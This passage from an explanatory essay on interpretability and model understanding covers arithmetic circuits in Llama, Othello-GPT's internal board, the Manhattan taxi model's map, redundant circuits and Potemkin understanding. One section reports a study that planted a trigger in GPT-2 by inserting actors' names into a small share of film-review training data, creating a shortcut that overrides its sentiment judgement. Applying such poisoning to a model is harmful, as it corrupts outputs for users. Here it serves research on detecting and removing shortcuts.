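The best evidence comes from copying states between tasks, because the search procedure had never trained on such mixtures. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", and in month questions the copied states worked about as well as the model's own calculations. Copying the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model give 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never made it more likely to name a month. "Three" and "fifteen" both lead to March, but the model gave different numbers for them, so the state in layer 18 contains the full sum, not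 the month.

A plausible explanation for the strange answer 114 is that questions about months never involve sums above 36, so the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds. When the state is inserted into a plain sum, the model has to get the hundreds from elsewhere.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues also identified the neurons that do the adding. Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, write strongly into the part of the stream that holds the result of a sum. All but one of the neurons that do the same for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28. The researchers switched off either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer's MLP.

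| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons left on | The 28 neurons switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, 1 to 12 later | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 later | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 later | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The neurons form separate groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit ordinary decimal numbers. No group has a period of 12, 7 or 24.

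In Llama's MLP layers, each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from the stream, and about 17 of the 28 neurons use one quantity for each input. In a neuron with period 5, for example, one quantity is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is large when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, and the sum is then also one more than a multiple of 5. Each neuron in a group pushes the state in its own direction on the group's circle, with a strength that depends on the inputs, and the combined push points to the sum. This comes much closer to supplying the missing step in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account than any earlier work on a model of this size.

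Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, uses 6 + 8 as an example. The result is 0 on the circle with period 2, and 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 all fit these results, so the larger circles are needed to tell them apart. A circle with period 100 could in principle identify every number below 100 on its own, but neighbouring numbers are so close together on it that the small circles are needed for precision. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons with period 2, which separate odd from even sums, the model moved probability to the months on either side of the correct one.

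They also steered the model by changing its position on the circles, using directions learned from plain sums alone. On average, this shifted the answers about months, weekdays and hours as predicted. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and steering hardly affected some prompts, such as "three months after January". The model also seems to number weekdays from an unexpected starting point, with Monday as 5, and the researchers say they can't explain this.

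### A circle with no part in the sum

Feucht and colleagues ask whether structure in representations implies structure in computation. For the months, it doesn't. Llama's states for the months form a circle, the shape that an elegant method for this task would use, but the model adds in another way. A researcher who stopped after finding the circle would have had convincing evidence for a method the model doesn't use.

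Llama's mistakes had already suggested that it adds ordinary numbers and then converts the total to a month. If it moved around a circle of months instead, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. But Llama was right every time when the sum was 12 or less, and only 55 per cent of the time when it was higher. Accuracy was 68 per cent for sums from 13 to 24 and 31 per cent for sums from 25 to 36. When Llama failed, it had often added correctly but not converted the total to the right month. Feucht and colleagues took prompts it had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", and copied the result into a plain sum. They recovered the right total (30, in this case) 63 per cent of the time.

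The circle of months may still have some other use. It reappears at the last token shortly before the model gives its answer, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 into February. It could also be a by-product of how words for months are distributed in text, since other researchers have shown that such statistics are enough to produce circles. By contrast, changing the circles for numbers changes the answer, and the neurons that write to them are the ones the model needs.

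### When shortcuts fix the answer

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two shortcuts, neither of which can add on its own. Suppose that the path for rough size always gives an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum, and that the path for last digits is always right. Only the true sum would then fit both, so together the two paths would answer every problem correctly and would be a correct method for addition. The school method is similar, since it relies on a memorised table for adding single digits. Queloz and Beckmann use Haiku's addition as their example when they warn against ruling out understanding as soon as a heuristic is found.

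The argument needs each shortcut to hold in every case, but Nikankin and colleagues found that many in Llama 3 8B don't. When a neuron for even numbers stays inactive for 226, the right answer is no longer guaranteed and depends on whether the remaining neurons push strongly enough toward it. A rule also covers cases outside the familiar range, which Haiku's method does only in part. The hundred entries in its table for last digits are enough for numbers of any length, but its path for rough size uses features such as one for "near 36 plus near 60", which doesn't help with 3,600 plus 6,000.

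Transformers can add more systematically than this. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer that adds numbers digit by digit. The researchers verified its full mechanism, then placed it inside a larger network, which reused much of its circuitry for subtraction. The language models in these studies may be at a disadvantage because of how their input is split into tokens. Llama receives 226 as a single token, but the school method needs separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model given one digit per token might use another mechanism.

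Among models trained on ordinary text, the evidence for a rule is strongest in Llama 3.1 8B. It uses the same 28 neurons for four kinds of question, the sort of unification that Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher look for. The model also has the causal structure that Budding requires for tacit knowledge of a rule, because it has states for the two inputs and for their sum, and swapping any of them changes its answers to months questions as a + b predicts. Neither memorised answers nor a patchwork of unrelated heuristics would explain why a sum can take the place of a month, although each of the 28 neurons could look like a heuristic on its own.

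This applies to the addition, for numbers up to about 100. Llama's conversion of sums to months, such as 14 to February, fails too often to count as a rule for taking remainders, and Llama also does poorly when a prompt directly asks for a remainder. Its accuracy also depends on the wording. When Feucht and colleagues asked which month a birthday would fall in, accuracy for one to twelve months ahead dropped from 81 to 51 per cent. When they asked which month a pregnant woman would give birth in, it dropped to 19 per cent, perhaps partly because some of those prompts put the birth as much as twelve months away.

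## Does an accurate internal map show understanding?

Llama's circle of months suits questions about months, but the model doesn't use it to add months. In two other experiments, small transformers developed accurate structures and used them. One tracked the board in the game of Othello, and the other had a street map of Manhattan. The Manhattan network also made mistakes, which at first led researchers to conclude that it had no coherent map.

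Researchers call such a structure a world model. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) defines this as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules for how those states change. Many people see a world model as a sign of understanding. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng called the Othello network a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, and said that language models do understand the world to some extent.

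### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

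Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, and the training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time on games it could not have seen.

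They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, but probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time. These probes can't have worked out most of the board themselves, because the same kind of probe was wrong over 25 per cent of the time on an untrained network.

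In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes could read this with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy. The earlier linear probes had been trained to read a disc's colour, which depends on an interaction between its owner and whose turn it is, since "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe can't compute that combination, which would explain the earlier failure.

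To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one square, such as from white to black, and let the network continue. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single vector, and could also make the network treat an occupied square as empty.

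The unreachable boards are strong evidence against lookup, because no game in the training data could have contained them. The edits also show that the network's internal board can be wrong. After an edit, it no longer matches the game in the prompt, and the network makes the predictions that would be correct for the edited board.

It is less clear whether this supports Ng's claim about language models in general. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. But these models, too, were trained on Othello games for the experiment. The results show that such networks can build a model of a small, fully defined world from sequences of symbols, but they don't show that a chatbot has built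 a model of the world people write about.

### One board, many local rules

Finding the board inside Othello-GPT doesn't explain how the network computes it. A person could replay the game one move at a time, but that takes up to 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 research report, found many separate rules that each deal with a small part of the board. When a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards marking them as that player's. The rule applies regardless of whose discs were on B4 and C4, so the shift is sometimes in the wrong direction, and the network then needs more layers to get these squares right.

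The network also seems to recognise legal moves by detecting separate patterns of discs. The report counts 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, and finds that individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which is useful because a corner, for example, can't be a legal move in the first few turns.

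In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The answers explained over 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a particular move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases where that pattern was present, but in only 0.8 per cent of cases where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific but small, so the network must have other ways of reaching the same prediction.

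Othello-GPT may not always need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the model often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty. Even then, editing the model's internal board changed its predicted moves as expected.

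This looks like a patchwork of heuristics, but one reader's comment on the 2024 report questions whether that rules out an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If a chip ran them all at once, someone who examined them individually might see only a mass of unrelated rules. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules.

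Othello's rules can be described briefly because they are the same everywhere on the board. But Othello-GPT has different neurons for different squares, so what it learned about diagonals at one corner may not have helped it with the other corners. On accounts that tie understanding to unification, this counts against the claim that it understands the game. On the other hand, its local rules contribute to a single internal representation of the board, which leads to the right moves even in positions that can't occur in the game. A collection of rules that worked only in familiar positions should have done much worse.

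### The taxi model and its impossible streets

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that successful probes may wrongly suggest that a network has a sound world model. The taxi model that Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* seemed to be an example. They turned data on Manhattan taxi rides into sequences that give a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "N NW NE E", and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and the networks' internal states appeared to encode the taxi's location.

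But a network can predict legal moves well even if it represents almost nothing about the game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that chose columns at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

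They therefore looked at longer sequences. A network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same intersection, and different continuations after routes that end at different intersections, wherever the streets differ. The taxi networks did poorly on these tests. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that best fitted the networks' routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Performance also collapsed when they forced the taxi to take detours. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

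That conclusion assumes that a network's errors show it has no map. But a taxi driver with an excellent map can also lose track of which corner they are at and try to turn where there is no street.

### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside one of these networks, trained on random walks through the city. To find a feature for each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many visits to it and subtracted the overall average. They could then tell where the taxi was by comparing the network's state with these features. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this method was right at least nine times out of ten.

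They tested whether the network uses these features by moving the taxi internally. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one block from its destination, and another intersection, T, is also one block from the destination but in a different direction. If u is the feature for an intersection and h is the residual stream, the edit is

h′ = h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X).

In 93 per cent of 200 such cases, the network then chose the turn that leads from T to the destination. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8 per cent of cases when the researchers used features for random intersections instead.

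A map also has to show which intersections are connected. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the feature for one intersection, gave the network a turn to make, and checked which of the 4,516 intersection features grew most. The feature for the correct next intersection grew most for 77 per cent of streets and was among the top five for 93 per cent. These results are far better than chance, but the evidence for an accurate record of the streets is somewhat weaker than that for the intersections.

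To reach a destination, the network uses both the map and what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pair of directions in the residual stream that encode which way the destination lies. When they removed the compass, over 99 per cent of turns were still legal, but the share of long rides that reached their destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

The illegal turns mostly came from errors about the taxi's location. The features for thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the residual stream, so they interfere with each other. This usually does little harm, because the signal for the true location is much stronger. But that signal weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 from its destination. A feature for the wrong intersection could then become the most active, and the network would choose a turn that was legal there but not at the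 taxi's true location. This situation almost never arose in training, where the destination was typically 9 turns from the starting point, compared with 32 in the test. Such states made up 5 per cent of the test but accounted for 57 per cent of its illegal turns.

Most of these confusions don't cause an illegal turn. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features, so the network is most likely to confuse those. It can then recover its true location from its record of recent positions.

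The results also cast doubt on the test that compares two routes to the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs, including 94 that failed the test. In every pair, the network's state after each route correctly identified the shared intersection. The network failed because the full rides were difficult, not because it treated one place as two.

If poor localisation causes the errors, correcting the network's representation of its location should reduce them. After every turn, the researchers added the feature for the correct intersection. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the share of rides with detours that were completed rose from 63 to 72 per cent. This supports their diagnosis, but more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed, so the edit either didn't fully correct the location or left other problems.

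The same tests gave very different results for networks that had trained on other kinds of routes.

| Training routes | Intersections the researchers could reliably identify | Streets a probe could recover | Test rides without an illegal turn | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 13% | 24% | 72% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with random variations | 17% | 12% | 75% | 0.2% |
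| Random walks | 99.6% | 89% | 91.5% | 63% |

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion seems right for the first two networks, which had a working compass but a poor map. The networks without a good map made more errors, so errors are still evidence against a map. But the third network shows that errors alone don't prove a map is missing. Beckmann and colleagues also found that a narrower network trained on random walks made fewer illegal turns than the original, although its map was no better.

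Millière and Buckner point out that a failure need not show a lack of competence, because something unrelated to the ability may have interfered. Queloz and Beckmann call the taxi model's problem misrecruitment, meaning that the network applies sound circuitry to the wrong situation. How much the model's illegal turns count against its understanding of the city depends on the account of understanding. They hardly matter if understanding a city means having an accurate representation of how its streets connect. They matter more for Hills and de Regt, who tie understanding to abilities, because someone who understands a city can use a map of it on unfamiliar journeys.

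### Why a domino never falls

Gupta and Pruthi argue that even an accurate and reliable world model can fall short of understanding. They leave open the possibility that AI systems could understand things, but deny that tracking states is enough. One of their examples comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. A signal then runs down one path if the network finds a divisor and down another if it finds none.

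Suppose someone asks why a particular domino on the path for divisors never falls. The best explanation is that 641 is prime. A system that tracks every domino could truthfully answer that the neighbouring domino never fell, and give the same kind of answer for that one, but a list of standing and fallen dominoes includes no statement about primes.

Mathematical proofs raise a similar problem. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes assumes that a finite list contains them all, then multiplies the listed primes together and adds 1. A system could check that every step follows from the previous ones without representing why anyone would consider this number. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who want to understand a proof also want to know why its steps come in the order they do. Gupta and Pruthi's third case, which they take from Karl Popper, is Niels Bohr's theory of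 the atom. Someone could picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits without knowing that Bohr proposed these orbits to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

One reply is that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if researchers can add any abstract state they like, no failure of understanding could count against the world-model approach. The approach would then build into the states the understanding it was meant to explain.

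This is a good objection to adding states on paper, but researchers can look for such a state inside a network. If a network that predicts the dominoes had a feature for primes, they could suppress it for 641 and check whether the network now predicts a signal on the path for divisors. The claim that a network represents the explanation can therefore turn out to be false. Haiku's preeclampsia features passed a test of this kind.

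The objection is also weaker for simple worlds. A move in Othello is legal because it traps a line of discs, and a turn in Manhattan is illegal because there is no street. In both cases, the board state or the map contains the explanation. The board state doesn't explain why one legal move is better than another, but Othello-GPT trained on random moves, so it never had to learn that.

### Six places and fifteen connections

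Even a system that represents the right explanations may be unable to learn about anything new. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, distinguishes the ability to use a map from the ability to make one. Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. The map records which of the 15 possible connections (6 × 5 / 2) between the places exist.

In this example, the map has six places, A to F, joined by passages AB, BC, BE, CD, DE and EF. To find the shortest route from A to F, each system first goes to B, the only place next to A. From B it can reach C and E, and from E it can reach F, so the shortest route is A–B–E–F. Neither system needs to have stored this route, and both give the same answer to every possible question about the map.

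Now both systems receive reports about a different environment with the same six place names. The reports state whether a passage connects each of the 15 pairs of places. The passages are AC, CF, BF, BD and DE. The first system records them in a new map and answers that the shortest route from A to F is A–C–F. The second has no procedure for turning reports into a map, so it keeps the old one and still answers A–B–E–F, although it was told that there is no passage from A to B.

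The two systems gave the same answer to every question about the original map, so no such question could have revealed this difference. Even thorough testing of how well a system uses a map therefore can't prove that it could make another.

Learning also comes in several forms. Wu describes a system that can adopt a new rule for classifying devices when someone states it, but can't work the rule out from labelled examples, even when only one rule fits them. Another system can learn from examples chosen for it but can't choose useful ones itself. Given sixteen chances to query a device, it picks the same one every time.

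Wu applies this distinction to Ng's claim about Othello-GPT. The experiments show that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, but not that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Training produced the representation by repeatedly adjusting the network's weights, and a network whose weights no longer change might not be able to learn in the same way. Similarly, Wu's second system could have learned its first map before losing the ability to make others.

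### A narrower claim

These limits don't diminish what Othello-GPT can do. Most people who find their way around Manhattan with a map have never surveyed a street, and it would be odd to conclude that they don't understand its layout. Wu holds that such limits restrict what people can justifiably say about a system based on a finding, but don't cancel the system's achievement. The evidence supports Ng if by "understands the world" he means that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to work out legal moves, but he needs further evidence if the phrase also implies that the network could learn other games.

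Knowing how a system works can justify crediting it with abilities that nobody has tested. Wu's map users search outwards from the starting point, checking every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. This procedure always finds a shortest route if one exists, so if we know that a system applies it to an accurate map, we can trust its answers about routes that nobody has tried.

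The taxi model has no such guarantee. Its map is imperfect, and its tracking of location fails more often late in a ride that is still far from its destination. For mechanisms that work only approximately, Wu recommends stating the range of cases in which they are likely to succeed. The network trained on random walks can reasonably be credited with representing Manhattan's intersections and most of its streets, and with using them well on rides like those in its training. The experiments give no evidence that it could learn Boston's streets from a list of directions without further training.

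## What follows when reliable and unreliable mechanisms run side by side?

The Manhattan network made illegal turns although its map was accurate, because it sometimes failed to track the taxi's position. A large language model has many more mechanisms that can affect an answer, and several of them, some reliable and some not, may contribute to the same task. They all add their outputs to one residual stream, from which the model has to produce a single next token. The model can therefore give a right answer through an unreliable mechanism, or a wrong answer even though it contains a reliable one.

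### Many circuits for one task

If a prompt mentions that John and Mary visited a shop and then ends with "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads that copy this name into the prediction, along with backup heads that normally do little. When the researchers disabled the main heads, the backup heads took over.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked instead for several circuits that can each do the task alone. They treated GPT-2 as a network of about 32,500 connections between its heads and MLP layers. A search procedure learned which connections to keep and set the rest to zero, aiming to keep as few as possible while the model still preferred "Mary" to "John". The researchers then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections it had already chosen.

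Two of these searches produced circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, 4.1 per cent of the connections in either. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. For eight other benchmark tasks, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent. Twenty searches on the original task produced circuits that were right 99.6 per cent of the time on average. Together, these circuits used 7,382 connections, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

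Those 11 might be an essential core. On their own they still gave the right name over 90 per cent of the time. Three of them form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer and a late attention head to the output, and these three alone gave the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. Cutting any one link breaks the chain, yet GPT-2 as a whole still got at least 99.8 per cent right. Cutting any two links lowered its accuracy by nearly 70 percentage points to about 31 per cent, well below guessing, so the cuts interact strongly.

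No single connection is essential, but the group of three is harder to do without. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52 per cent. When they banned all three from the search, it found no circuit that was more than 80 per cent accurate. The search succeeded without the three connections only when the researchers ran it separately on prompts where the repeated name comes first and on prompts where it comes second.

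Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for this task and that all of them are active in normal operation. Their results also fit a less dramatic reading. Suppose a hundred components each add 1 to the score for "Mary", and the right answer needs a total of 10. Any ten are enough, but it would be odd to call two groups of ten separate mechanisms just because they don't overlap. The paper's own mathematical explanation is similar: among so many possible subsets, many will add up to nearly the same result.

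The circuits are also less independent than their small overlap suggests. When the researchers removed the 1,158 connections of one circuit, GPT-2's accuracy fell to 46 per cent, although most of the other circuit remained. That other circuit may need some of the 96 shared connections, or the rest of the model may interfere with it unless switched off. Either way, finding one sufficient circuit doesn't show that a model depends on that circuit alone.

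### When unreliable parts outweigh reliable ones

Code such as "print(str(str(str(412" needs four closing parentheses. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied seven models that can each produce up to four closing parentheses as a single token. All seven made no errors when the code needed one or two, but every GPT-2 model failed every time the code needed four.

The researchers checked which of the four possible tokens each attention head and MLP neuron favoured. Most of the accurate components were accurate for only one number of parentheses, and many components raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. A few were much more reliable. In CodeLlama-7b, one of the 1,024 heads was right almost every time for all four numbers, more often than the whole model, which was right 96 per cent of the time.

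The researchers then amplified the most reliable heads by a factor of between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying only ten of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads raised its accuracy from 0 to about 100 per cent on prompts that needed three or four parentheses. The model remained almost perfect on the easier prompts, so these heads don't simply favour longer runs of parentheses. In Pythia 6.9B, amplifying either of two separate groups of four heads was enough to raise accuracy to about 100 per cent.

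Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial prompts may exaggerate the benefit. The gains in arithmetic were mostly much smaller. Llama 3 8B improved from 82 to 84 per cent on addition, and GPT-2 XL still got every addition problem wrong. But it is hard to explain how such a modest change could repair GPT-2 XL's performance on parentheses unless the model already had most of what the task requires.

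Reasoning can suffer from similar interference. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Early layers favour B, because "A are" came before B earlier in the prompt. Some heads then detect that B occurs twice, and a head in layer 11 lowers B's score, which leaves C ahead. When ordinary words replace the letters, the model still needs this circuit, but there is evidence that heads carrying world knowledge also affect the answer.

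Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the result with two valid arguments, one that goes from apples to edible fruits to fruits and another that goes from apples to vegetation to institutions. A model is less likely to accept the second, which sounds less plausible. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering can reduce the influence of plausibility and make models more accurate. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both people and models reason better when the logic agrees with what they know about the world.

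The circuit in GPT-2 Medium implements only a limited kind of logic. A mechanism that lowers the score of a repeated term would also favour C after "All A are B. Some B are C", even though those premises don't imply that all A are C. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that these models don't learn general, abstract rules of logic.

### Judging a film by its actors

An unreliable mechanism can also produce right answers. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into about 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, using one actor only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

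The trained model's accuracy was about 77 per cent on reviews with their original names. Putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered accuracy there from 70 to 33 per cent. Putting the same actor into positive reviews raised it from 84 to 97 per cent, so the shortcut would have improved accuracy on a test set with the same pattern as the training data.

Early MLP layers process the name, and a few late attention heads then attend to it and push the model towards one verdict, regardless of the rest of the review. Switching off these heads cut the average harm of a misleading name from 30 percentage points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. So GPT-2 also had a better way to judge reviews, which the shortcut had often overridden. Because the researchers planted the correlation, the experiment shows how easily such a shortcut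 can develop but not how common shortcuts are.

### Explaining a rhyme scheme and then breaking it

Someone who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually follow it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem. But when it completed such a poem, it paired "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly answered that these words don't rhyme.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to question whether exams designed for people can show that a model understands something. An exam covers only a tiny share of the possible questions about a concept. It works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks haiku lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get haikus wrong in the same way each time, so a few questions can reveal the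 mistake.

To make this precise, let f be a person's interpretation of a concept, which classifies any example or definition x as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people actually have. A small set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in F,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

A model's interpretation may lie outside F, in which case the model can get everything in S right and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

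Researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they failed about 40 per cent of the time at producing an example of it, and equally often at editing one. They also misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, while random guessing would misclassify half.

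In another test, each model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own work in a separate query. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 (always consistent) to 1 (no better than chance), while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 0.03. The scores varied widely between models, so they are a poor guide to how later models would perform.

Mancoridis and colleagues use examples to argue that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. But many students can recite a definition that they can't apply, so a correct definition may be weak evidence of understanding in people too. The researchers partly addressed this by also requiring correct answers to several classification questions. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further questions.

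### Illusion or partial understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues call what such models have an illusion of understanding. Their results show that a good definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could use the concept. But "illusion" also suggests that nothing lies behind the definition, and the rhyme example is evidence against that, since GPT-4o had enough information to recognise its own mistake. As Queloz and Beckmann point out, a model's answers alone can't show whether the mechanism for applying a concept is missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed.

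David Freeborn, in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sees uneven performance as a sign of real but fractured understanding. In his view, a system understands a property of a domain if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities in the domain, is stably connected to it, and supports reliable predictions. He argues that neural networks often meet this standard, but typically with a patchwork of mechanisms that each work over a limited range.

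Freeborn adapts the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's distinction between unified and "monstrous" theories. In a unified theory, evidence for one part supports the others. For example, if a law of gravity correctly predicts the tides, we have reason to trust its predictions about the moon. A monstrous theory only lists separate claims, so success with one is no reason to believe another. The small network that learned to add on a circle was monstrous while it relied on memorised sums, and became unified when a single algorithm produced all its answers.

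Freeborn argues that patchworks are common because they tend to form first in training, and once a network makes few errors, a more general method would hardly improve its score. The small network learned a general method only because its training also penalised large weights and the task had a simple rule to learn. The film-review model fits another part of the hypothesis, that networks often learn regularities that hold only in their training data.

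Freeborn doesn't think a patchwork rules out understanding, since people also walk, catch balls and use language without deriving what they do from a few principles. But the hypothesis is about neural networks in general, so a doctor can't use it to tell whether a particular answer came from a reliable part of the patchwork.

### Present, recruited and in control

Queloz and Beckmann developed their account for decisions like the doctor's. They call language models "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality jointly determine each answer. They avoid "fractured" because it suggests damage, whereas parallel mechanisms can also make a model more accurate and robust.

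Queloz and Beckmann's account centres on sound circuitry, which they define relative to a task and a range of cases. Its internal states must correspond, and not by accident, to the parts of the domain that matter for the task. The circuitry must also give reliable answers across that range when the model uses it properly. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it contains sound circuitry for the task (presence), the case activates that circuitry (recruitment), the model applies it correctly (correct recruitment), and the circuitry controls the output (control).

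| Failure | Likely cause | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B gets a subtraction wrong | Neurons that should respond stay inactive | Recruitment |
| The Manhattan network makes an illegal turn | It uses its map with the wrong location | Correct recruitment |
| GPT-2 XL closes too few parentheses | Unreliable components outweigh reliable heads | Control |
| GPT-2 calls a negative review positive | Heads that respond to an actor's name override the rest | Control |
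| GPT-4o breaks a rhyme scheme | Unknown, because the evidence is only behavioural | Unknown |

A model can also fail because answering at once leaves it too little computation to use the mechanisms it has. In that case, letting it write out intermediate steps may help.

The conditions let Queloz and Beckmann separate the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the sound circuitry is, and hold is how reliably the model recruits it correctly and lets it control the answer. A model that always uses a crude method could get the same test score as one that often fails to use an excellent method. The first model needs more basic training to replace its method, while the second may only need later training to use its method more consistently.

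Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which better coordination greatly improved a model's performance. Researchers found that a reasoning model's written solutions consisted of a few kinds of steps, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The base model it was built from could already produce the activations for these steps. When a simple classifier selected the next kind of step and steered the base model towards it, most of the performance gap between the two models disappeared.

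Under this definition, a model understands what it is doing only when sound circuitry controls its answer. GPT-2 XL contains heads that could help it close four parentheses, but when it gets them wrong, those heads don't control its answer, so it doesn't understand what it is doing. Philosophers who tie understanding to abilities, such as Hills and de Regt, could accept this conclusion. The definition also doesn't assume that understanding carries over from one ability to another, so GPT-4o might understand rhyme schemes when it explains them but not when it writes poems.

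### Two tempting inferences

If a model can do a task in several ways, some natural arguments against its understanding no longer work. Queloz and Beckmann describe two of them. The localisation fallacy goes from an idle circuit to a lack of understanding:

1. In some cases, a model does a task with a sound circuit, C.
2. In other cases, it does the same task without using C.
3. Therefore, no sound circuitry produces its answers in those other cases.
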